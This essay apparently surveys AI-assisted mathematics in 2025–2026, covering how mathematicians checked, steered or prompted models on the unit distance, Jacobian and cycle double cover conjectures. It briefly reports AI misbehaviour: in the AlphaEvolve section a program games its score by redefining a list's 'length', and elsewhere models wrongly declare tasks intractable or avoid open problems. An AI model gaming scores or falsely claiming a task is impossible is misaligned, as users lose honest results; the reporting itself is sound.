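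### What people did with the proof

Accounts differ on what the mathematicians contributed. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Gary Marcus relays the writer Cal Newport's description, in which mathematicians found the counterexample inside a long transcript of the model's reasoning, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a proof. OpenAI's paper contradicts this. It reprints the model's final answer from before any grading or rewriting, and that answer is already a complete, very terse proof of about two pages.

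The answer was also selected automatically. According to OpenAI, its researchers began to examine the proof carefully only after an AI grading pipeline reported high confidence in the answer. They used AI tools to help verify and rewrite the proof, then sent a draft to outside mathematicians. The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a shorter proof with comments from each author. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the number theory, writes there that he was quickly convinced. Another author, Victor Wang, thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the argument is short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

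Software has since confirmed most of the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems the proof cites. A separate formalization by a system called Aleph Prover assumes the same two theorems.

People also improved the result. The model used a long list of primes, but Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that a single one is enough, and the companion paper's example uses the prime 101. The model's proof gives no value for δ. The simplified proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Sawin then raised to 0.014. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

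Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, found that the AI-generated paper did not properly cite closely related ideas already in the literature. If a person had left them out, readers would assume that the person didn't know the work, but a model has in some sense been trained on all of it.

### Whether people had already suggested the approach

The main dispute over the model's autonomy arose from a passage in the companion paper. In it, Jacob Tsimerman, then at the University of Toronto, writes that he once tried to build a counterexample himself. At the suggestion of a colleague, Boris Alexeev, he considered a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, meaning f stays below some limit. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress.

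Online critics say that Alexeev works for OpenAI and conclude that someone close to the model already had the key insight. They add that staff could steer a model without leaving a trace by restarting it from an earlier point whenever it went in the wrong direction.

Tsimerman's account doesn't support that conclusion very well. He reports that Alexeev suggested number fields of bounded degree, but the proof depends on fields of growing degree. Sawin explains why the step from one to the other is hard to see. Repeating Erdős's construction in any fixed number field of this kind gives Erdős's bound again. Larger fields therefore look no better than small ones, so there is no reason to try a sequence of them.

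So people had thought of looking for a counterexample in number fields, and at least one had thought of the decisive step but given it up. The prompt contains neither idea, and no published evidence suggests that a person gave the model either one during the run. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), reports that the model spent most of it looking for counterexamples, moving quickly through a vast range of ideas and becoming methodical only once the right one came up. This looks like a search, but the public version of the reasoning is abridged, and outsiders can't use it to rule out restarts.

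A later test makes it less plausible that people secretly steered the model. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the chart shows success about half the time at the largest token budget. If the proof had needed secret corrections, the model should not have found it that often without them. This assumes that the repeated runs were unguided, and the only evidence for that is OpenAI's word.

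The companion authors disagree more about how substantial the idea was than about who had it. Bloom writes that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to doubt Erdős, believe that other number fields would help, and know enough class field theory to finish. Few people meet all four conditions. Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but that nobody had a reason to bring them together. Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, and guesses that the series is fairly short here. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, without hesitation.

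Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got the public model GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. This is a little evidence that a hint can make up for a weaker model. But Ma worked after OpenAI's announcement, when anyone could know which hint to give.

### How many problems OpenAI tried

OpenAI has not said how many problems its collection contained, how many the model failed to solve or what the runs cost. Marcus complains that "we have a numerator but not a denominator". The chart partly fills this gap for repeated runs on this one problem, but the problem drew attention because the model solved it. Estimating the chance of success on a famous open problem chosen in advance would require a different experiment.

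Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom tested five models on open Erdős problems in August and September 2026. Bloom had criticised the use of his whole list as a benchmark, because many of the solved problems were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known methods. He therefore picked the open problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The resulting set had 68 conjectures, stated in Lean. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance, a limit of $300 and an offline library of papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

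Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. The total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 in all, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
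| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Repetition helped with the last three problems but not with 56 others, which the model failed to solve in any of 172 completed attempts. On this evidence, a famous Erdős problem is much more likely to be too hard for such a model than to need a few more tries.

The division of labour had also changed since December. Bloom chose the problems and reviewed the Lean statements that had no earlier version. After that, people didn't have to read anything until Lean had accepted a proof, so the failed attempts cost money but took almost no expert time. The successful proofs still took work to understand. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until experts write full papers.

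## Projects in which a mathematician steered throughout

In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the models worked without guidance, but many mathematicians converse with a model for hours or weeks and respond to what it produces. Three accounts describe such work in enough detail to distinguish the mathematician's contributions from the model's. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Knuth's friend Filip Stappers used Claude on a problem about routes through a grid. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, Jang and Ryu (2025) used GPT-5 Pro to answer a question about a standard optimisation method. *The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes two months of work with Claude and ChatGPT on formulas for approximating integrals.

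| Project | Human moves | Model's moves | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | Posed the question, demanded a log, restarted the model, proved the result | 31 explorations, ending in a rule for odd sizes | Crashes and skipped log entries | About an hour |
| Nesterov's method | Chose the problem and a simpler version, discarded wrong arguments, returned promising ones | Many candidate arguments and the final proof | About 80% of the arguments; the authors missed one error | Three evenings |
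| Integral formulas | Supplied the approach, broke up the tasks, checked each step | Long algebra and several proofs | Missing factorials, a circular proof, a wrong constant | About two months, after ten weeks of student work |

Stappers contributed almost no mathematics during his sessions, while Bui-Thanh contributed a lot.

### Stappers and the grid problem

The problem concerns m³ points, each with three whole-number coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one for each coordinate. Each arrow leads to the point where that coordinate is 1 higher, or 0 if it was m − 1. The task is to find a rule that, for every m above 2, divides all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved m = 3, and Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16.

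Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the question in Knuth's exact words and told it to record the result of each test program in a file before starting the next. He had to repeat the instruction about recording results after every two or three programs. He also restarted Claude when it stopped on random errors, which lost some earlier results. Knuth doesn't mention Stappers giving Claude any mathematical hints.

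Claude changed direction several times on its own. In its 15th exploration it sorted the points into layers by the sum of their coordinates. It then used random search to solve small cases, and after the 25th exploration it concluded that random search could not give a general construction. The 27th attempt nearly worked, and in the 29th Claude ruled out a family of similar attempts. In the 30th it returned to a solution from the 20th and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. This led to a rule that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested it for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved it for all odd m. He also showed that it is one of exactly 760 valid rules of its type.

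A script could have sent Stappers's reminders, so this was close to an undirected run. The log may still have helped, since the decisive step reused a result from ten explorations earlier. Claude did worse on even values of m, solving m = 4, 6 and 8 but finding no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly, and he stopped the search. The even case was still open when Knuth revised his note on 2 March 2026. Nobody tried a mathematical hint, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

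### Ryu and Nesterov's method

Gradient descent is a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum, so that after k steps the gap to the lowest value shrinks like 1/k² instead of 1/k. But a function can have many lowest points, like a valley with a flat floor, and nobody knew whether the steps settle on one of them or drift among them forever. According to OpenAI, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, picked a version of the problem that others had tried but that might have a short proof. He worked on it for three consecutive evenings.

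Ryu and his co-author Uijeong Jang began with a continuous version, in which a point X(t) moves according to X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0, like a ball rolling into a valley with friction that fades over time. GPT-5 Pro generated many arguments, mostly wrong. Jang and Ryu filtered out the wrong ones, kept a consistent set of established facts, and asked the model to develop any new idea that looked promising, even if it was only partly right. They also decided when an approach was exhausted.

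The final proof is short. Suppose the path keeps returning close to two lowest points, z₁ and z₂. For any lowest point z, earlier researchers had defined an energy

E(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖²,

where f* is the lowest value of f. This energy never increases, so it approaches a limit. Subtracting the energy for z₂ from the energy for z₁ cancels the terms that contain only the height or the speed. That leaves th′ + 2h = H(t), where h is the squared distance to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂, and H is the difference between the energies. Since H approaches a limit, h must too. But h is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever the path is near z₁, and close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever it is near z₂. Both can hold only if z₁ and z₂ are the same point.

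Ryu and several other researchers had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. Once Ryu and Jang had this proof, they gave it to the model and asked for a version that covers Nesterov's actual step-by-step method. They are confident they could have done this themselves in a day or two. The choice to start with the continuous version probably mattered more, since GPT-5 and later versions failed when given the step-by-step problem directly.

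Jang and Ryu's filtering also missed an error. The 3 in the equation is one value of a friction constant r, and the first version of the paper claimed partial results for r between 1 and 3. The error invalidated the whole argument for those partial results. Jang and Ryu say they had checked it less carefully because it was not their main result.

### The integral formulas, in order

Hermite quadrature approximates the integral of a function f from a to b using the values of f and its first n − 1 derivatives at a and b. The classical formula for the error uses the 2n-th derivative, which some functions don't have. Tan Bui-Thanh, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted a formula that needs only the n-th. He proposed applying integration by parts "backwards" n times, which introduces n free constants, and choosing the constants so that the result matches Hermite's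 rule. Two students worked this out for n = 2 and 3 but found the general case too messy. In mid-December 2025, Bui-Thanh asked AI models to help review their draft.

Bui-Thanh never says outright that the project would have stopped without him. He does say that the models often continued down unproductive paths when stuck, and that human intuition was "essential for course correction". The work went through five stages:

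1. The students had guessed a general formula for the repeated integration by parts. A model tested it for n = 3 and found it wrong. Bui-Thanh told the model which integral to start from, and it returned a "fully correct" formula with factorials missing. He caught the error, and a second model gave the right formula.
2. Bui-Thanh then got stuck himself. He had to show that the two rules agree only if their coefficients match one by one, which required functions that isolate a single coefficient. A model built them by multiplying powers of x − a by a smooth function that equals 1 near a and 0 near b.
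3. Matching the coefficients gives 2n equations for n constants, so half of the equations had to be redundant. Bui-Thanh suggested using symmetry. The model's first proof assumed the symmetry it was supposed to establish, and its second assumed another symmetry that doesn't hold in general. He explained the problem and told it to combine the integration formula with Hermite's rule. It then found a clean proof.
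4. Asked for simple formulas for all the constants, the model replied that there did not appear to be any. Bui-Thanh calls this answer "lazy". He asked for one constant and got −(b − a)²/(8(2n − 1)), which was right. The next was wrong, and when he asked for a check against known cases, the model admitted the error but argued that finding a correct simple formula was not tractable. He guessed which quantity it had miscalculated, and it then found the formula.
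5. While working out an error bound for n = 2, a model remarked that a function in the formula, the kernel, integrates to zero. Bui-Thanh saw that he could therefore subtract a constant from the second derivative, which made the bound 3.2 times smaller for eˣ on the interval from 0 to 1.

Without a mathematician, the project would most likely have stopped at stage 3 or 4, where the model had either a circular proof or no answer. In stage 3, the mathematician supplied a mathematical idea by telling the model to combine the two formulas. In stage 4, the mathematician mostly asked for a smaller step and tested the answer on known cases, and a harness could do both automatically. Testing on known cases might also have caught the missing factorials.

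Bui-Thanh estimates that the models reduced months of work to weeks. He also lists reasons not to generalise: he is an expert, the problem is mostly algebra, he reports only a successful project, and the systems date from late 2025.

### What mathematicians do between runs

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe three months' access to AlphaEvolve and observed them. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and a function that calculates the score. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

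After a 45-minute introduction, each participant chose their own problems. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks, and also analysed the system's logs and messages from a channel that participants shared with its developers. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and published several papers from them.

After starting a run, the mathematicians made sure it was working, then checked on it daily or every few days. They judged whether it was making real progress by looking at the score chart and at pictures of the objects the programs had built. They rarely read the programs themselves, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They let some runs continue to see whether a simpler solution would appear, and looked for ideas they could use on other problems.

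Much of their effort went into changing the score. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat slices in many dimensions) as possible, but the score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to succeeding. The participant suggested partial scores, and a developer proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions while still favoring complete ones.

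Other changes closed loopholes. One program raised its score by creating a new type of list with its own definition of "length". An automatic critic checked for common loopholes before each run, but new ones still appeared. One participant, whose history the researchers charted, ran short experiments and refined the set-up before starting runs of several days.

Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking", because users work out what they want by seeing what the system does with their request. It combines steering with problem choice, since each new score changes the question slightly. But nobody ran the original set-ups for the same length of time as a comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the revisions added. Unlike most mathematicians, the participants also had the developers' advice and no strict limit on computing.

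### A harness that asks for help

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that can work alone or ask a mathematician for help. A coordinating agent keeps a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. If part of a proof fails, the agent can retry that part, return to planning or open new branches.

If the harness remains stuck, it writes a progress note with the intermediate results, the point where it is blocked and any context the mathematician needs. The mathematician replies with instructions or corrects the note directly. The coordinating agent then updates the graph and resumes from that point.

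Mathematicians contributed a correction and a strategy to a proof about multiplying sparse polynomials, which have few nonzero terms. A mathematician noticed that an agent had dropped the factor log n from the running time m log n. The notation allows log n to be dropped from n log n, but not from m log n, because m is unrelated to n. The agent fixed the derivation and stored the rule. A mathematician also proposed deriving the result for finite fields from the result for whole numbers, and the agent proved the lemmas this required.

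Over two months the harness solved 11 problems, at least four of them without human participation. One problem was to determine whether every non-negative integer has the form x(x + 1)/2 + y(3y + 1)/2 + z(5z + 1)/2, where x, y and z are also non-negative integers. The harness used 137 subagents. Its original plan relied on a claim that turned out to be false, and a subagent that diagnoses failures replaced that claim with a weaker one that was still enough for the proof. Bui-Thanh had made this kind of correction by hand. Cao and colleagues don't say how many problems the harness failed to solve, so its rate of unaided success is unknown.

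### Whether the mathematician must lead

*The Mathematician Leads* (Hofer, 2026) argues for keeping a person in charge. Helmut Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, used OpenAI's Codex for several months on a geometry project he had spent about two years preparing. He found that when the model was uncertain, it sometimes drifted towards an easier, more familiar problem. In one calculation, it applied a symmetry to only one part of an object when the symmetry acted on two parts together, which led to an attractive but incorrect simplification.

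Hofer records such corrections in a "research profile", a set of instructions that he tests in later sessions and removes if they don't help. One instruction is to treat "Do you agree?" as a request for an independent check. He accepts that models can generate ideas, but wants the mathematician to set the direction, decide what counts as evidence and when to give up on an approach, and take responsibility for the results. Zimmer and colleagues also keep the researcher as principal investigator. They believe mathematical research can't be fully automated, but decline to speculate about whether that will change.

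Part of this position is about who should answer for a published result, which no experiment can settle. The claim that models go wrong without a person to direct them is testable, but these authors all chose to steer, and they report little about what happens when no one does. Hofer says he has not established his case. He proposes comparing four conditions on new work: no profile, a generic manual, the mathematician's own profile and another researcher's profile. That would be a good test of profiles, but it wouldn't show whether the model needs directing, because a mathematician would direct it in all four conditions.

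Jang and Ryu come closest to a control. After they announced their result, they tried a single prompt from James R. Lee on the same model, GPT-5 Pro, and got a correct proof of the continuous version on the third attempt, without any steering. Steering the model to that proof had originally taken several evenings. However, the new prompt stated that the path converges and suggested considering pairs of possible limit points. Jang and Ryu call this hint "quite mild", but it seems stronger than that, because considering two such points leads naturally to comparing their energies, the step Ryu had missed. The result was also public by then, so people knew which approach worked. The rerun replaced steering with a supplied idea, and someone still had to recognise which of the three answers was correct.

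Models have also improved since most of this work. Hofer found the model he tried in 2025 useful only for routine tasks, but changed his mind after using a newer one. Public models working without human replies answered two of First Proof's questions correctly in February 2026 and seven in October, though the questions were different. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol needed little more than encouragement not to give up. A claim from 2025 that a model needs step-by-step guidance is therefore weak evidence that current models do.

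But these successes all began with a precise question, while the formulation of Hofer's project is still changing. Mathematicians also continued to guide some of the most ambitious work of 2026, including Buckmaster and Alpöge's collaboration on the Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Measuring what such guidance adds would require running the same model on the same question without it, preferably before the answer is published. Jang and Ryu found that GPT-5.2 Pro could also prove their theorem when forbidden to search the web, but they couldn't tell whether its training data included their proof.

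## Short prompts: the Jacobian and cycle double cover conjectures

In July 2026 AI models settled two conjectures much better known than Ryu's question or Knuth's grid problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Neither announcement mentioned weeks of conversation with a mathematician. OpenAI published its full prompt, which contains a lot of encouragement and almost no mathematical help. Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the prompt that produced it isn't public.

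### The Jacobian conjecture and the counterexample

Anyone who knows the output of the rule y = 2x + 3 can work out the input. This isn't possible for y = x², because 2 and −2 both give 4. The slope of y = x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the curve turns round. A polynomial with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, so each output comes from exactly one input.

The Jacobian conjecture extends this idea to rules that take several numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. For three inputs and three outputs, it combines nine slopes, one for each pairing of an input with an output, into a single number whose size is the factor by which the rule stretches small volumes. Near any point where the determinant isn't zero, different inputs give different outputs. According to the conjecture, which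 Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, a rule whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed by a rule that also uses polynomials. This would mean that a rule that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole, as Cook (2026) explains in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on 19 July. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers, here called u, v and w:

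- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, which leaves the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then:

- u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

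The output is the same. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves u unchanged and reverses the signs of v and w, which are zero here, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives this output. Three inputs share an output, so no rule can recover the input from it. A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture is false for three variables. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows that it is also false for any larger number, because one can add further variables and leave them unchanged. The case of two variables is still open.

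The example is much harder to find than to check. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calculates that the determinant of such a map could have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

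Tao also gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three pairs of factors to the same cubic. A small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, so if the two factors share no root, one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Once the scale of the factors is fixed, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. Tao then restricts it to a three-dimensional set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and obtains Alpöge's map up to trivial changes of variable. He has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why this last step works.

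### What people gave Fable 5

Alpöge's own account is a short post on X. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested trying this problem. Alpöge thanked him and his "other close friend fable", which had worked throughout the football World Cup final.

Mathew's contribution was choosing the problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions of their own, but Mathew didn't have to invent one. Keller had asked this question 87 years earlier, and any list of famous open problems would have included it.

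Much less is known about Alpöge's part. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported that week that neither the details of his prompts nor the model's output were public, and he didn't respond to Roytburg's request for comment. People outside Anthropic can't tell how many runs he started, how much compute they used, whether he corrected the model, or whether he told it to look for a counterexample. The prompt may not have been short. 听雨 (2026), in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁*, a Chinese profile that draws on Scientific American's reporting, describes how Alpöge usually works. He chooses a problem and a direction, has a group of internal Claude agents work on it using large numbers of tokens, shows any progress to experts he trusts, and continues using their comments. If he did this for the Jacobian conjecture, the project was more like Bui-Thanh's than like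 a single request. But the profile describes only his general habits, so the result could be either an A or a C on the Aletheia scale.

Other people have guessed at the missing details. The blog post *The tool is not the author* says that Alpöge steered Fable through far more candidate polynomials than anyone could check by hand, but his announcement describes no such search. He certainly had the expertise to steer one, and Tao's count suggests that a search through candidates would have needed good guidance.

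A Hacker News user, j2kun, passed on a claim that the example was derived from an older one by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, which has formulas that involve division. The claim came from a conversation with Claude, where Claude's answer was that this was "almost certainly" the origin. A model explaining an answer afterward has no special knowledge of Alpöge's run. Another user replied that nobody could know, since Alpöge hadn't shared his conversation, and that he might even have put Vitushkin's example in the prompt.

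A third possibility is that an idea came from the training data. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes an author of a related manuscript, who says an unfinished version had been online since January 2025 without their knowledge. The author's "understanding" is that AI models were later trained on it. Fable 5 could have been, since the file was public, but the statement doesn't establish that it was, or that the manuscript contained the decisive idea.

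The uncertainty doesn't affect the counterexample. By 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked it in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Others published Lean checks on 20 July, and Gao records that an infinite family of further counterexamples also appeared that day (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026).

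### Rebuilding the discovery from hints

Since Anthropic hides its models' chains of thought, one Hacker News user tried to recreate the discovery. SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, showed one copy of Fable the counterexample and asked it to write a prompt that would lead a second copy there without revealing it. If the second copy succeeded, the first removed some details. If it failed, SonOfLilit showed the first copy a progress report and asked it to edit the prompt to prevent the wrong turn. The second copy eventually succeeded, with the help of hints that SonOfLilit summarises roughly as follows:

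- Avoid two standard ways of rewriting the problem, which trade a lower degree for more variables and make a simple example look complicated.
- Use three variables, because two are probably not enough.
- Look for a map that sends three inputs to a typical output, because a two-to-one map can't work.
- Combine two steps whose determinants are x and c/x, so that their product is the constant c, and deal separately with the trouble at x = 0.

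These are strong supplied ideas, since they include the existence of a counterexample, its number of variables and roughly how to build it. The first copy wrote them with access to the answer, and they were edited until they worked. The second copy's success is therefore weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do in July with only the question, and no evidence of what Alpöge typed. The original run may also have taken another route. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives one, which van den Essen worked out after a colleague had sent him the answer, although he had published a book on the conjecture in 2000.

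The experiment sets a rough upper limit on the help Fable needs, in the spirit of Gowers's proposal to measure difficulty by hints. It is rough because SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, stopped simplifying the prompt when it was time to sleep. SonOfLilit also doubts that the short summary would work consistently without a good harness. To measure unaided ability, someone would have to give fresh copies of Fable the bare question many times, without web access, and publish how many succeed. OpenAI's chart for the unit distance problem comes much closer to this.

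### The cycle double cover conjecture and its proof

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges, and a cycle is a loop of edges that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits off part of the graph. The cycle double cover conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles such that each edge lies on exactly two of them. A graph with a bridge has no such list, because a loop that crossed the bridge would have no other way back.

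In a tetrahedron, for example, the four triangular faces are cycles, and each of the six edges borders exactly two faces, so the faces form a double cover. The borders of the regions work the same way in any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without crossings. The hard cases are graphs that have no such drawing. The problem is at least 80 years old, according to a 1987 letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte that Zhang (2026) cites in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, though news reports described it as 50 years old.

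*OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) explains how the proof builds on an older theorem by François Jaeger. Jaeger showed that one can label each edge of a bridgeless graph with three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels around every point add up to zero, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The new proof uses linear algebra to turn these labels into colours, giving each edge two colours so that every colour appears an even number of times around each point. The edges of any one colour then split into cycles. Since every edge has two colours, it lies on two cycles.

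Noga Alon of Princeton told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short. Thomas Bloom also praised it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves...*, but criticised its lack of citations. In this case, at least, we can trace the main ingredient, Jaeger's theorem, to the literature, and nothing in the published prompt told the model to use it.

### What the prompt contains

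OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* fills almost two pages, so it is short only compared with weeks of steering. It was written for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which could use up to 64 agents at once. It helps to sort its instructions by whether they would fit any other open problem without rewording.

| Instruction | Would it fit any problem? | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
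| Exact definitions, and a list of partial results that don't count | No | Problem choice |
| Assume that a complete proof exists | Only if the statement is true | A guess about the answer |
| Start with varied approaches, keep agents independent, drop blocked routes | Yes | Search management, as in a harness |
| Consider algebraic viewpoints, flow formulations, embeddings and other approaches | Only partly | A very weak supplied idea |
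| Check for repeated edges, two-edge cycles and circular arguments | Only partly | Advice on checking |
| Launch new rounds and work for at least eight hours | Yes | Encouragement |

The fourth row is the closest the prompt comes to a strategy. Jaeger's labels are a flow, and the proof is algebraic, so two of the listed approaches were relevant. But they appear among many others, with no sign of which will work, and any graph theorist who knew the problem would have listed them. The prompt also instructs the main agent not to reveal the currently favoured approach to most of the other agents. An instruction such as "try to turn Jaeger's flow into pairs of colours" would have supplied a specific idea for the proof, which the list does not.

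The assumption that a proof exists is harder to classify. It contains no method, but it directs the model to one side of the question, and OpenAI's staff couldn't know that it was the right side. For the Jacobian conjecture, the same assumption would have directed the model to the wrong side. A script could replace this guess by running two prompts, one asking for a proof and one asking for a disproof, using about twice the compute.

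The checking advice probably came from someone who knew how proofs of this conjecture go wrong. It may stop the model from returning a false proof, which would leave people fewer to reject afterwards, but it doesn't help the model find a correct one. OpenAI's prompt document doesn't include the number of runs or of other conjectures tried. The prompt forbids the model to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that staff adapted a template they also used elsewhere.

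### What encouragement can do

Encouragement is a form of steering, even in the first prompt. A person who expects the model to stop too early can write "keep going" in advance instead of sending it later. This can make the model use more test-time compute and return to a problem after its first approaches fail, though it adds no mathematics.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to get the model to put in the effort. Many mathematicians have seen models avoid an open problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it. Price and Barreto had a similar problem with GPT-5.2. This can happen even after a problem has been solved. Two days after Alpöge's post, Cook asked Claude about earlier opinions on the Jacobian conjecture, and Claude insisted that the conjecture was still open. OpenAI's prompt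 explicitly forbids that kind of reply.

It is unclear whether the encouragement made the difference. The Decoder reports that the run took just under an hour, far less than the eight hours in the prompt. With 64 agents, the combined working time could have exceeded eight hours, but nothing indicates that the model counted it that way. The deadline may have kept the model from giving up after ten minutes, or it may have had no effect. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the prompt several times with the encouraging lines and several times without them. It would also have to test those lines separately from the rules for managing agents, which could easily matter more.

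Encouragement alone has also failed. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* describes how a team at Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model quickly gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question. OpenAI's much stricter prompt ruled out such substitutes, so the two attempts don't make a fair comparison. But *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) emphasises that the proof of the hypothesis that followed in November needed extensive guidance from Alpöge.

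### Which problems suit a short prompt

Both July problems can be stated precisely in a few lines, so nobody had to spend weeks deciding what to ask, as Hofer did. For the Jacobian conjecture, a model looking for a counterexample can also calculate the determinant and compare the outputs itself. It can discard thousands of bad candidates this way, so selection and checking take almost no human effort. A person can tell before starting whether a problem allows such checks, which makes this a practical guide for choosing problems, though it helps only if the conjecture is false.

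Proofs lack this advantage, and the cycle double cover run relied on adversarial agents instead. It probably helped that the missing argument was short and started from a known theorem. Sutherland suspects that many supposedly hard problems have easy solutions that were missed because the problems' reputation discourages experts and students from spending time on them. He expects models to find more of these solutions. That is plausible, but a person choosing the next famous conjecture can't know beforehand whether it has a short proof.

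Another possible explanation is that mathematicians had neglected one side of the question. This fits the unit distance problem well, since Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove that conjecture. It fits the Jacobian conjecture less clearly, because Vitushkin's example shows that some people had explored how it might fail. They may instead have neglected a particular kind of example. If SonOfLilit's first hint is right, the standard ways of rewriting the problem made a simple three-variable map harder to see. The explanation doesn't fit the cycle double cover conjecture at all, since that conjecture turned out to be true, as the people who posed it had guessed.

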